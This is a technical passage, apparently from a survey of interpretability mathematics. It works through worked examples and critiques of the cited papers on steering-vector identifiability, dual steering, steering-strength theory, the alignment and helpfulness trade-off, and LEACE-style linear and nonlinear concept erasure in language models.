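For formality, politeness and humour, the researchers computed a vector v from 50 contrasting pairs of prompts at a middle layer. They then added a random vector orthogonal to v, without estimating the null space. They compared texts generated with the original and perturbed vectors, using scores based mainly on marker words. The average difference was 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible.

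By the paper's own estimate, only 20–25% of a random orthogonal vector's squared length lies in the null space, so it is not a null-space vector. Adding it to v also leaves all of v in place, so the target behaviour could persist even if no two vectors were equivalent. The procedure, as described, scales the perturbation so that the new vector is about as long as v. Because the perturbation is orthogonal to v, it must be short by Pythagoras' theorem, which makes similar results unsurprising.

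The orthogonal vector alone, without v, achieved 95–100% of the original effect. The null-space argument does not predict this, because a null-space vector should have no effect by itself. If a random direction scores as well as the steering vector, a more likely explanation is that the score barely measures v's contribution.

Another test uses the output scores instead of marker words. It divides the distance between the outputs under v and under v + v⊥, where v⊥ is orthogonal to v and equally long, by the distance between the outputs under v and under a random vector of the same length. True equivalence would give a ratio of 0. The six ratios ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, and Venkatesh and Kurapath count any value below 1 as support for equivalence. But v is closer to v + v⊥ than to the random vector, by a factor of √2 on average. If the distance between outputs were proportional to the distance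 between vectors, the ratio would be about 0.71, and the reported values average 0.70. The most likely next word was the same under v and v + v⊥ in 81–96% of cases, so adding v⊥ often changed the rest of the distribution but not the top prediction.

The researchers also repeated the text comparison with four kinds of prompt, including medical and legal topics, emails and ethical dilemmas. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt type, the difference between the two vectors ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations. They describe most of these differences as small, but all of them exceed their equivalence threshold of 0.2.

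### Assumptions said to restore uniqueness

ICLR lists an earlier version of the paper as *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. According to that version's abstract, four structural assumptions can restore identifiability: statistical independence, sparsity, data from several environments and consistency across layers. The retitled version's abstract omits this claim and says only that structural constraints are needed. The experiments did not test whether such constraints work, according to the retitled version's limitations section.

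The supporting arguments differ in strength:

- **Independence.** If a representation is a linear mixture of statistically independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, a standard theorem recovers the mixing directions up to order and scale. Real traits may not qualify, since formal texts also tend to be polite.
- **Sparsity.** If v has few nonzero coordinates and J approximately preserves the lengths of all sufficiently sparse vectors, only one sparse vector can explain the measured effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that Jacobians do not generally have this property. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates.
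- **Several environments.** Requiring the same predictor to work in every environment can recover the underlying factors up to an invertible transformation, under strong assumptions. That does not single out one vector.
- **Consistency across layers.** Requiring a vector to correspond to suitable vectors at later layers can exclude some candidates, but there is no proof that only one remains.

### What non-uniqueness threatens

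If v₀ has no effect on any input at any strength, v and v + v₀ steer equally well. Steering is less reliable when two vectors are equivalent only on the prompts and strengths tested.

For example, suppose the layers after the edit compute h₁ + max(0, h₂) from a representation with two coordinates, and h₂ is −5 on every test prompt. Small changes to h₂ don't affect the output on these prompts, so the null space is the second axis. At strength 1, adding either (1, 0) or (1, 3) raises the output by 1. On a new prompt with h₂ = 0, the same edits raise it by 1 and 4, respectively. At strength 3 on the original prompts, they raise it by 3 and 7. Behavioural tests on the original prompts at strength 1 would not reveal either difference.

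Researchers sometimes also use a steering vector v as a probe, monitoring a model by computing v · h. Adding a null-space component to v leaves its steering effect exactly the same but changes these readings. For a test prompt with h = (2, −5), the two vectors in the example give readings of 2 and −13. Successful steering therefore cannot establish that v · h measures the concept, or that the cosine between two steering vectors reflects how the model relates two concepts.

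The model's activations provide evidence about its concept directions that is missing from its outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath let the researcher observe activations, but they define equivalence by comparing outputs alone. A choice of model, layer and prompts determines a single difference of average activations. Researchers can test whether this vector separates new examples of the concept from non-examples and whether it recurs with other prompts. If it does both, that is evidence about how the model encodes the concept, though many other vectors may steer the model just as well.

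## Guarantees about the whole output distribution

Vectors that steer a concept equally well can affect the rest of the vocabulary very differently. The intervention theorem limits these effects only within pairs of words. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues object that "logit differences are not probabilities". They propose dual steering, which changes the target concept while keeping the distribution over all words as close as possible to the original.

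### KL divergence and the expected word vector

The softmax probabilities can be written as P(y | λ) = exp(λ · γ(y) − A(λ)), where A(λ) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(λ · γ(y)) over the vocabulary. The KL divergence between the distributions at two embeddings is then

D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ) · (λ′ − λ).

This is the height of A at λ′ above its tangent plane at λ, which is never negative because A is convex. Such a measure is called a Bregman divergence. If A were ½‖λ‖², the divergence would be half the squared Euclidean distance, so the usual geometry is a special case that does not match the softmax.

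The gradient of A is the expected word vector,

φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) = Σ_y P(y | λ) γ(y).

If "king" and "queen" each have a 50% probability in a context, φ(λ) is the midpoint of their two vectors. Park and colleagues call φ(λ) the dual coordinate of λ. When A is strictly convex, λ and φ(λ) determine each other, so both can be used as coordinates for the same distributions.

A straight line between two embeddings is usually curved in dual coordinates, and vice versa. For example, at the midpoint between the embeddings of "a black dog" and "a white dog", an image model gives more probability to pictures of a black-and-white dog, which fit both captions. At the midpoint between their dual coordinates, the model spreads probability over pictures that fit either caption.

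The usual way to steer with a probe β_W is to add it to the embedding, although a probe is not a displacement. Dual steering adds it to the expected word vector instead:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ_W.

Word vectors transform in the same way as probes, so this sum is consistent.

### What dual steering minimises

The theorem assumes an exact probe, meaning that the log-odds of the concept W equal β_W · λ + b at every embedding λ. Setting the concept to a chosen level then means moving to the hyperplane β_W · λ = c. We want the point on this hyperplane that disturbs everything else least.

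Park and colleagues define "everything else" by dividing the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs and neutral words. A distribution is concept-factorisable if each word in a pair has probability P^W(w) × P^Z(pair), with the same P^W for every pair, and each neutral word has probability P^Z(word). The off-target distribution P^Z therefore has one entry per pair and one per neutral word. An ideal edit moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged.

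By Theorem 3.1, if some point λ̂ on the hyperplane minimises D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ), then φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ_W for some number t. If the distributions at λ₀ and everywhere on the hyperplane are also concept-factorisable, λ̂ minimises the off-target divergence D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ) as well.

For the first part, the derivative of the divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At a minimum this vector must be orthogonal to every direction within the hyperplane, so it is a multiple of β_W. For the second part, factorisation splits the divergence into

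D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m₀ D(P^W_λ₀ ‖ P^W_λ) + D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ),

where m₀ is the total probability of the paired words before the edit. An exact probe gives the concept the same probability everywhere on the hyperplane, so the first term is constant. Minimising the total is then the same as minimising the second term.

If the order of the two distributions is reversed, the first term is multiplied by the pairs' probability after the edit, so an edit can shrink that term by moving probability to neutral words. Park and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain why adding a vector directly to the embedding often makes unrelated words more likely.

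Factorisation is a strict condition because it requires all pairs to have equal log-odds at λ₀ and at every point of the hyperplane. For a softmax, this forces the counterfactual differences to be the same vector, so "queen" minus "king" must equal "actress" minus "actor" in length as well as direction, although Definition 2.1 allowed the lengths to differ. If the condition fails, the first part of the theorem still holds, and dual steering minimises the total divergence for a given probe reading.

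### Two theorems, two steering vectors

To compare the guarantees, we add "friend" at (2, −2) to the four-word example and start from the embedding (0, 0), where all five words have probability 20%. Both gender differences equal (2, 0), so (2, 0) is an exact probe and every distribution is concept-factorisable. We want to raise the probability of the female word within each pair to 0.88, which requires an embedding whose first coordinate is 1.

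| | Before | Exact embedding vector, to (1, −1) | Dual steering, to (1, −0.14) | Adding the probe, to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 20% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| queen | 20% | 10.4% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| King | 20% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Queen | 20% | 10.4% | 45.8% | 52.1% |
| friend | 20% | 76.5% | 26.0% | 19.2% |
| Odds of King to king | 1 | 1 | 2.35 | 2.72 |
| Off-target KL | 0 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

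The intervention theorem guarantees that the odds within pairs are preserved, and the vector (1, −1) satisfies it exactly. Capital and lower-case forms stay equally likely within each pair, but "friend" gets more than three quarters of the probability. The theorem for dual steering concerns the off-target distribution as a whole. Dual steering has the smallest off-target divergence that any embedding can achieve at this level of the concept, but it makes "King" more than twice as likely as "king".

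The conflict arises because the example has only two dimensions. Once the first coordinate is fixed, the second alone determines both capitalisation and the share of "friend". If "friend" had a third coordinate of 1 and the other words had 0, the embedding (1, −1, −2.57) would preserve both. Dual steering would find this embedding because its off-target divergence is zero.

The smallest possible off-target divergence can still be large. In the two-dimensional example, as the female share within pairs approaches 100%, the divergence under dual steering grows without limit, and the output distribution approaches two thirds on "Queen" and one third on "friend". At a share of 0.88, simply adding the probe does almost as well as dual steering, so the theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the improvement.

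### Computing the path

Adding tβ_W to the expected word vector can give a point that no embedding produces. An expected word vector is an average, so it lies inside the convex hull of the word vectors. In the example, it starts at (1.6, 0) and can move right only to about (2.67, 0).

Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps. A small change Δλ moves φ by approximately Cov[γ | λ] Δλ, where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance matrix of the word vectors under the current probabilities. The basic algorithm solves

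Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ_W

for a small ε, moves the embedding by Δλ, and repeats with the new probabilities. The resulting path usually bends, and its direction depends on the context. Dual steering therefore does not supply one vector that works everywhere.

Confident predictions cause a numerical problem. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance matrix captures only the variation between those two words. The direction from "father" to "mother" is missing, and the equation has no usable solution. The regularised Newton method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix and solves

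(Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β_W,

then takes a step of fixed length along v. At first this spreads the probability over more words. Once the female words have enough probability, the covariance matrix includes the missing direction and the path can follow the probe. The added term means that the computed path only approximates the one in the theorem.

### Tests on words and images

Park and colleagues tested the method on the language model Gemma-3-4B, using contexts from a large collection of web text. They steered verbs towards their third-person, "-ing" and past forms, and English words towards French. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images, by treating a set of images as the vocabulary. Their probes were differences between average embeddings or between average dual coordinates.

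Dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better than adding the same probe to the embedding. In one Gemma context ending "to build and", adding the probe to shift "maintain" to "maintains" gave much of the probability to "to" partway through. Dual steering moved the probability directly between the verb forms. Adding the probe to steer "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog temporarily made a picture with both animals the top result.

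The advantage of dual steering over ordinary addition varied by probe. When the probe was a difference of average embeddings, ordinary addition often kept the total probability of the pairs steady and the off-target divergence low, though it could still reorder the off-target words. This fits the theory, because such a difference is a displacement. The comparison leaves out the vector from the causal inner product, so it does not show how dual steering compares with the method built for the intervention theorem.

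The exact-probe premise failed in these tests. At the same probe reading, embeddings on the dual-steering path usually gave the target concept a lower probability than embeddings of real contexts did. The concept's probability therefore varied across the hyperplane, but the second part of the theorem requires it to be constant. Park and colleagues call the premise stringent and note that their experiments edit only the softmax layer.

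### Earlier layers and longer texts

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the method to intermediate layers by treating the remaining layers as approximately linear. Let J be the Jacobian of the last-layer embedding with respect to an intermediate representation h. A small edit δ changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about

½ δ · Gδ, where G = Jᵀ Cov[γ | λ] J.

For a given change in the probe's reading, the edit that changes the output distribution least is a multiple of G⁺Jᵀβ_W, where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G. This result is accurate only to second order in the size of the edit, so the method again makes the edit in small steps.

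Wang and colleagues also state that this edit minimises the off-target divergence, to second order, when all pairs have the same log-odds. That follows if "off-target" means P^Z, but it can fail under their measure, which is the divergence among only the neutral words, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Suppose two neutral words at (0, 1) and (0, −1) replace "friend" and steering starts from the origin. The formula gives the direction (1, −0.6), which changes the odds between the neutral words. The direction (1, 0) raises the female share just as much and leaves those odds unchanged. The measure also does not count probability that moves from the pairs to the neutral words. In the "friend" example it is always zero, because there is only one neutral word.

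By this measure, the method did better than existing ones on three verb endings. When both methods reached the same target level, contrastive activation addition produced a median of 1.4 times as much off-target divergence as the new method on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times as much on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much on Qwen3-8B. Contrastive activation addition did better in about three cases out of ten. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, replacing G with the Euclidean metric made no significant difference.

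Long texts pose a further problem because each steered word becomes part of the context for the next. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of steering by the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' distributions over entire texts. This is the sum of the next-word divergences, averaged over texts that the steered model writes. They approximate the gradient of this divergence with covariance matrices that they compute once from the unsteered model. For last-layer steering vectors and texts of fixed length, the error is at most proportional to the square of the vectors' size, so the approximation can be poor for strong edits.

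For a single word, Entesari and colleagues also prove a bound that holds at any strength. Adding v to the last-layer embedding produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is at most

½ Σ_y (v · γ(y))².

Anyone with the word vectors can compute this bound, but it sums over the entire vocabulary and can be far larger than the actual divergence. For the vector (1, −1) in the five-word example, the bound is 12 and the divergence is 0.82.

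### What happens as the strength increases

Most people steer by adding a fixed vector, choosing its strength by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses this choice in an idealised model. The vocabulary is divided into separate groups of words, one for each concept, and every context contains words from only one group. Each word is more likely after contexts from its own group than after any others. Training can set each context's embedding freely, and the model reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. The steering vector is the average embedding of contexts with the target concept minus that of contexts without it.

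Steering with strength α then reweights the words exponentially:

P_α(z | x) ∝ P(z | x) exp(αM(z)).

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of word z in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Even without the idealisation, adding αv at the last layer of any softmax model multiplies the weight of each word z by exp(αv · γ(z)). The idealised data also guarantee that M(z) is positive for every target word and zero or negative for every other word.

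The derivative of a word's probability with respect to α is

P_α(z | x) × (M(z) − M̄_α),

where M̄_α is the average of M under the steered distribution. As α increases, M̄_α climbs from the lowest value of M towards the highest. Most words therefore gain probability until M̄_α overtakes their own M(z), and then lose it. Off-target words reach their peak at a lower strength than target words. Only the words with the highest M keep rising, so very strong steering eventually suppresses most of the target words too.

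The total probability of the target concept always increases with steering strength, along a roughly S-shaped curve. An off-target concept declines throughout if all its words have M values at or below those of every word outside it. Other off-target concepts can rise before they fall. If a concept contains no word with the highest or lowest M, its total probability tends to zero under strong steering in either direction. The paper's theorem gives this limit of zero, although its commentary says the probability returns to its unsteered value.

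The "friend" example shows that the premise about the sign of M is essential. Along (1, −1), the exponents are 0 for the male words, 2 for the female words and 4 for "friend", which is not a target word. The probability of "queen" peaks at 20.7% at strength 0.17 and falls to 10.4% at strength 1. By then the combined probability of the two female words has dropped from 40% to 21%, even though their share within the pairs has risen to 88%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe their result as slightly at odds with the intervention theorem, but the two do not conflict, because their result concerns total probabilities and the theorem concerns probabilities within pairs.

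A further theorem covers the model's average prediction loss on its training data. For small α, steering raises this loss by

½α² × the average variance of M(z) over contexts,

where z follows the model's own predictions in each context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. This depends on perfect training, which removes the term proportional to α. In an imperfect model that term can be nonzero, and a small edit in one direction would then reduce the loss.

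Another theorem applies to real transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These networks rescale their internal vectors before each layer uses them, which limits how much the later layers can contribute. As α grows, the steering vector outweighs everything else, and the output approaches a fixed distribution that does not depend on the prompt.

### Tests of strength on real models

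Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, with twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of individual words usually rose and then fell, as predicted, while a few kept rising. The plots include only words that were among the most likely at very high strength, so they do not show whether the prediction holds for the whole vocabulary. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was lowest near zero strength and levelled off under strong steering.

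The evidence for an S-shaped rise in the target concept is weaker. Another language model judged whether each generated text contained the concept, counting any related word, even in nonsensical text. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but the appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified. In one case, "evil" seemed to appear early, dip and return because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of the early rise.

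*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), by contrast, reports that automated ratings of how strongly the output expressed a trait peaked at moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. The permissive judge may explain part of the difference, since a text that repeats "happiness" contains the concept of joy without expressing it well.

### Desired behaviour against general usefulness

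Wolf, Wies and colleagues had earlier derived bounds on both sides of this trade-off in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024). They score behaviour from −1, when every answer is undesirable, to +1, when every answer is desirable. They assume that steering at strength r moves the last-layer embedding by a distance λr, where λ is here a number, and that a move of length 1 raises the log-odds of every desirable answer against every undesirable one by at least Δ.

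The log-odds of desirable behaviour then rise by at least Δλr, so a model with an initial score of B₀ reaches at least

tanh(Δλr/2 + arctanh B₀).

The lower bound rises almost linearly at first unless B₀ is close to −1, and it approaches +1 as steering gets stronger. The published theorem uses Δλr, but its proof gives Δλr/2, which doubles the strength needed for a given guarantee. With Δλ = 1 and B₀ = −0.5, the bound reaches zero at a strength of 1.1, whereas the published formula gives 0.55.

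For usefulness, Wolf and colleagues consider questions unrelated to the steered behaviour and assume that steering adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest answers. If P₀ is the original probability of the correct answer, its probability after steering is, with high probability, at most

P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) κ(1 + kr²)],

where κ and k are positive constants. This limit falls in proportion to r² when r is small. Wolf and colleagues infer that weak steering is efficient, because the benefit grows linearly and the harm only quadratically.

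The two bounds do not prove this. The second is an upper limit on usefulness, so the true loss could be much larger at any strength. It also establishes a loss only when it falls below P₀, which requires κ(1 + kr²) to exceed 1. In the paper's results, κ is at most 0.5. With κ = 0.5 and a typical fitted value of k = 0.125, the strength must be above 2.8.

The experiments support the inference better than the theorems do. On two versions of Llama 2 13B, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the behaviour score for harmful requests and racist statements. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions peaked near zero strength and declined roughly quadratically, with a moderate loss at 2.5. Performance on programming tasks followed a similar curve.

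Fitting the tanh curve to the behaviour scores gave margins Δλ between 0.5 and 3, but estimates from the embeddings themselves were only 0.1 to 0.4. The embedding estimates compared the averages of desirable and undesirable answers, whereas the theorem requires the margin to hold for every pair of answers. The steering strength that worked in the experiments may therefore be well below the strength at which the theorem guarantees success.

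## Removing a concept: what linear erasure proves

After steering by addition, a probe can still read the concept. Linear erasure is meant to prevent this. A company could use it to screen job applications with a classifier that has no access to gender. It could also help a researcher find out how much a language model depends on a concept, by removing the concept and measuring how much worse the model gets. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) measure readability by the loss of the best linear predictor, and derive the smallest affine edit that removes that readability.

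### Linear guardedness

Let h be the representation of a random input and Z its concept label, which takes k values. A linear predictor computes k scores, Bh + b, and a loss ℓ(Bh + b, Z) measures how badly the scores fit the label. A loss is convex if its value at the average of any two score vectors is at most the average of its values at those vectors. Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, and squared error, which least-squares regression minimises, are both convex.

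The representation is linearly guarded if, for every non-negative convex loss, no choice of B and b gives a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which depends only on the frequency of each label. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, had defined guardedness for cross-entropy alone. They called a representation ε-guarded if the best predictor in a given family lowers the loss by less than a tolerance ε.

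Write Zᵢ for the variable that is 1 if the label is i and 0 otherwise. Belrose and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent:

- The representation is linearly guarded.
- All classes have the same mean, so E[h | Z = i] = E[h] for every i.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every Zᵢ.
- Every linear function of h has the same average in every class.

Equal means imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Let μ = E[h]. For any linear predictor,

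E[ℓ(Bh + b, Z)] = Σᵢ P(Z = i) E[ℓ(Bh + b, i) | Z = i]

≥ Σᵢ P(Z = i) ℓ(B E[h | Z = i] + b, i)

= Σᵢ P(Z = i) ℓ(Bμ + b, i).

The last line is the expected loss of the constant prediction Bμ + b, so some constant does at least as well as the linear predictor.

The converse needs only cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to score i is the predicted probability of class i minus Zᵢ, and the best constant prediction gives class i the probability P(Z = i). If no weights improve on that constant, the derivative with respect to row i of B must be zero there:

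E[(P(Z = i) − Zᵢ) h] = P(Z = i) (μ − E[h | Z = i]) = 0.

The class means are therefore equal. The middle expression is also −Cov(h, Zᵢ), which proves the equivalence with zero covariance. So a representation guarded against cross-entropy is guarded against every other convex loss.

These premises are much weaker than those of the intervention theorem. They require only that the averages exist and that every class has positive probability. The result does not assume counterfactual pairs, a softmax or a particular layer, so it applies anywhere in any network, but it covers only predictors fitted to the representation.

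### The smallest edit that equalises the means

An affine edit with matrix R changes the covariance between the embedding h and the concept Z from Cov(h, Z) to R Cov(h, Z). The edit achieves guardedness exactly when R Cov(h, Z) = 0. For a binary concept, every column of Cov(h, Z) is a multiple of the difference δ between the two class means, so the condition is Rδ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix, which removes all information from the embedding. LEACE is the solution with the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings.

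To derive it, we assume h has mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ. The whitened vector s = Σ^(−1/2)h has uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. Its class means differ by Σ^(−1/2)δ, and we let u be the unit vector in that direction. We can write any edit as R = AΣ^(−1/2), and the mean squared change is the sum of the squared entries of A − Σ^(1/2).

Guardedness requires Au = 0, so (A − Σ^(1/2))u = −Σ^(1/2)u for every permitted A. That part of the change is unavoidable. The rest disappears if A agrees with Σ^(1/2) on all vectors orthogonal to u, which gives

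R = Σ^(1/2) (I − uuᵀ) Σ^(−1/2).

Read from right to left, the formula whitens the representation, projects out u and undoes the whitening. The argument works for any inner product used to measure the change, so the same edit minimises the change under all of them. If the mean is μ instead of zero, we apply R to h − μ and add μ back.

Substituting for u gives a more revealing form:

r(h) = h − [(Σ⁻¹δ) · (h − μ) / ((Σ⁻¹δ) · δ)] δ.

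LEACE measures the concept with the probe Σ⁻¹δ and removes it by subtracting a multiple of the displacement δ, a difference of averages like those used in contrastive activation addition. The probe and the displacement each transform correctly under a change of coordinates, so the edit is the same in every coordinate system. An orthogonal projection uses δ both to measure the concept and to remove it, so its effect depends on the coordinates.

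For a numerical case, take two equal-sized classes centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with overall covariance

Σ = [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

Here Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.5), so LEACE subtracts x₁ − 0.5x₂ from the first coordinate and sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is E[(x₁ − 0.5x₂)²] = 2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. Orthogonal projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), for a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2. Both edits keep x₂, whose mean is the same in both classes. LEACE also replaces x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂, which adds no information about the concept beyond what x₂ already contains.

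The example also shows why an older method, iterative nullspace projection, needs many rounds. It fits a probe, projects out the probe's direction and repeats until probes fail. Projecting out (1, −0.5) leaves the difference between the class means 45% as long as before, because the probe is not parallel to that difference. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) and mean projection instead project out the differences between class means. They reach guardedness in one step but usually change the representation more than LEACE does.

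### What a threshold can still read

The abstract of *LEACE* states that the method prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept. This is correct if "detecting" means achieving a lower convex loss. But a classifier usually compares its score with a threshold, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

Suppose the representation is a single number, and two equally common classes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 3. The class means are equal, so the representation is linearly guarded and LEACE does not change it. Yet a linear rule that assigns every value above 1.57 to the wider class is right 62% of the time. A nonlinear rule that assigns values to the wider class when their absolute value exceeds 1.57 is right 74% of the time.

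A linear threshold can be far more accurate when the distributions are skewed. Suppose two classes are equally common, one always has the value 0, and the other has −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%. Both means are zero, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies 99.5% of inputs correctly. A logistic probe would still fit a constant, because with any useful slope, the loss on the rare value of 99 would outweigh the gains elsewhere. Guardedness therefore places no useful general limit on the accuracy of a linear threshold.

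In a language model, applying LEACE to the last-layer embedding makes the average log-odds between any two words the same in contexts with and without the concept, because those log-odds are a linear function of the embedding. The average probabilities can still differ. If the log-odds follow the skewed example, one word has a 50% chance against the other in every context of the first class, but only a 28% chance on average in the second.

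Allowing a small tolerance in cross-entropy leaves another gap, because a predictor within that tolerance can still be right every time. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always assigns the correct one of two labels a probability just above one half. At 0.51, its cross-entropy is only 0.02 below that of a constant predictor. They therefore define a separate version of guardedness based on accuracy, which requires that no linear classifier beat chance by ε or more. This is a stronger condition than LEACE guarantees. If it holds and the concept is balanced, the prediction frequencies of any binary linear classifier differ between the two groups by at most 4ε, summed over both labels.

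These statements concern the distribution used to compute the means. On new data, the class means will differ slightly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the original signal is strong, the squared difference, measured in whitened coordinates, is of order d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples. They also point out that a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data performs at chance by construction, so this common check provides no evidence about new inputs.

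### Early results on trained models

The 2023 experiments compared LEACE with earlier methods on models that are now old. In BERT, a Google language model, the researchers erased each word's part of speech (18 possible tags). Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The most it ever needs to remove is the number of classes minus one, because the variables Zᵢ add up to 1, so their covariances with h add up to zero.

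A second experiment erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The true-positive gap compares how often the classifier recognises the women and the men who work in a profession. Its root mean square over professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. The theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees equal average scores for all women and all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within each profession.

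Erasing a concept at one layer may achieve little, since later nonlinear layers can make it linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. The procedure fits the edits one layer at a time, starting with the first. Each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive, so later edits must be fitted to those changed vectors rather than to the unedited model's.

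The table shows the effect of scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text with the model's predictions.

| Condition | Loss in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 |
| Random subspace of the same dimension removed | 0.69 |
| LEACE at every layer | 1.73 |
| Word frequencies alone, without context | 2.90 |
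| SAL at every layer | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, but the comparison with SAL suggests caution about the size of the effect. Both edits achieve guardedness, but SAL made the model worse than predicting from word frequencies alone, so much of its damage must come from removing or distorting other information. Some of the increase under LEACE may have the same cause. The random subspace is a weak control for this, because its directions need not carry as much variance or correlate with as many useful features as the erased ones.

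Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector. During scrubbing, this made the vectors at certain layers of some models grow until the computation failed. Mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection fixed the problem. Any weighted average of the two still sends δ to zero, so it preserves guardedness.

### Stacked classifiers and nonlinear readers

A guarded representation is often fed to another classifier, whose predictions may reveal the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if that classifier has two labels and guardedness is defined only against predictors that threshold a linear score and output one of two fixed probabilities. If no such predictor can lower the loss by ε from the representation, none can do so from the classifier's labels, because thresholding twice is equivalent to thresholding once. However, LEACE does not satisfy this premise.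 In the example with N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), the rule that is right 62% of the time can output the probabilities 0.62 and 0.38, which lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.66.

With more labels, the protection can fail completely. For example, if four equally common clusters lie at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and only the first two have the concept, then both class means are the origin and the data are linearly guarded. A softmax classifier with one label per cluster can still identify the cluster, and therefore the concept, because choosing the largest of four linear scores is a nonlinear operation.

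To test this, the researchers used RLACE, an earlier method that trains a projection against a linear adversary, to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. They then searched for artificial labels that would reveal gender, and four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of it. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less. The experiment therefore shows that a multiclass classifier can reveal an erased concept, though one trained for an ordinary task may leak less. A language model's output layer is also a softmax classifier, with tens of thousands of labels, so the linearity of its scores does not prove that it ignores an erased concept.

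To stop every possible reader, an edit has to make the new representation h′ statistically independent of Z. Information theory limits what can then survive. The entropy H(h) is the average number of bits needed to specify h, and the mutual information I(h′; h) is the number of those bits that h′ reveals. If the edit sees only h and h takes finitely many values, then

I(h′; h) = I(h′; Z) + I(h′; h | Z) ≤ I(h′; Z) + H(h | Z).

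When erasure is perfect, I(h′; Z) = 0, so h′ can keep at most H(h | Z) bits of information about h. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives this bound and a lower bound on how much information about Z leaks when an edit keeps more.

Suppose h identifies one of eight equally common words: "king", "queen", "actor", "actress", "father", "mother", "uncle" and "aunt". It carries three bits, one of which is gender. Merging each counterfactual pair into a single value erases gender and keeps two bits, the most that any edit erasing gender can keep. An edit that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least half a bit about gender. If "king" made up a larger share of the male words than "queen" did of the female words, merging the pairs would not erase gender completely.

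*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which a trained network reaches the same limit. An encoder computes h′ from h, and a decoder reconstructs h from h′ and the concept label. If reconstruction is perfect and h′ is independent of the concept, then h′ keeps as much information as any independent representation could. The theorem assumes independence, so its new part is about what the edit preserves. The theory also assumes that an unknown function computes h from the concept and a second factor independent of it. Training only reduces sample estimates of the reconstruction error and the dependence, and Simai et al. state that it may not reach the ideal conditions. To switch the concept, one can give the decoder a different label.

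Other nonlinear methods rely on measurement. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) gradually remove dependence on the concept and track the loss of useful information. They report that this loss is smaller for the better-disentangled representations of more capable models. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), concepts became steadily harder to recover as a projection kept fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block all nonlinear readers without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

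### Sparing a correlated concept

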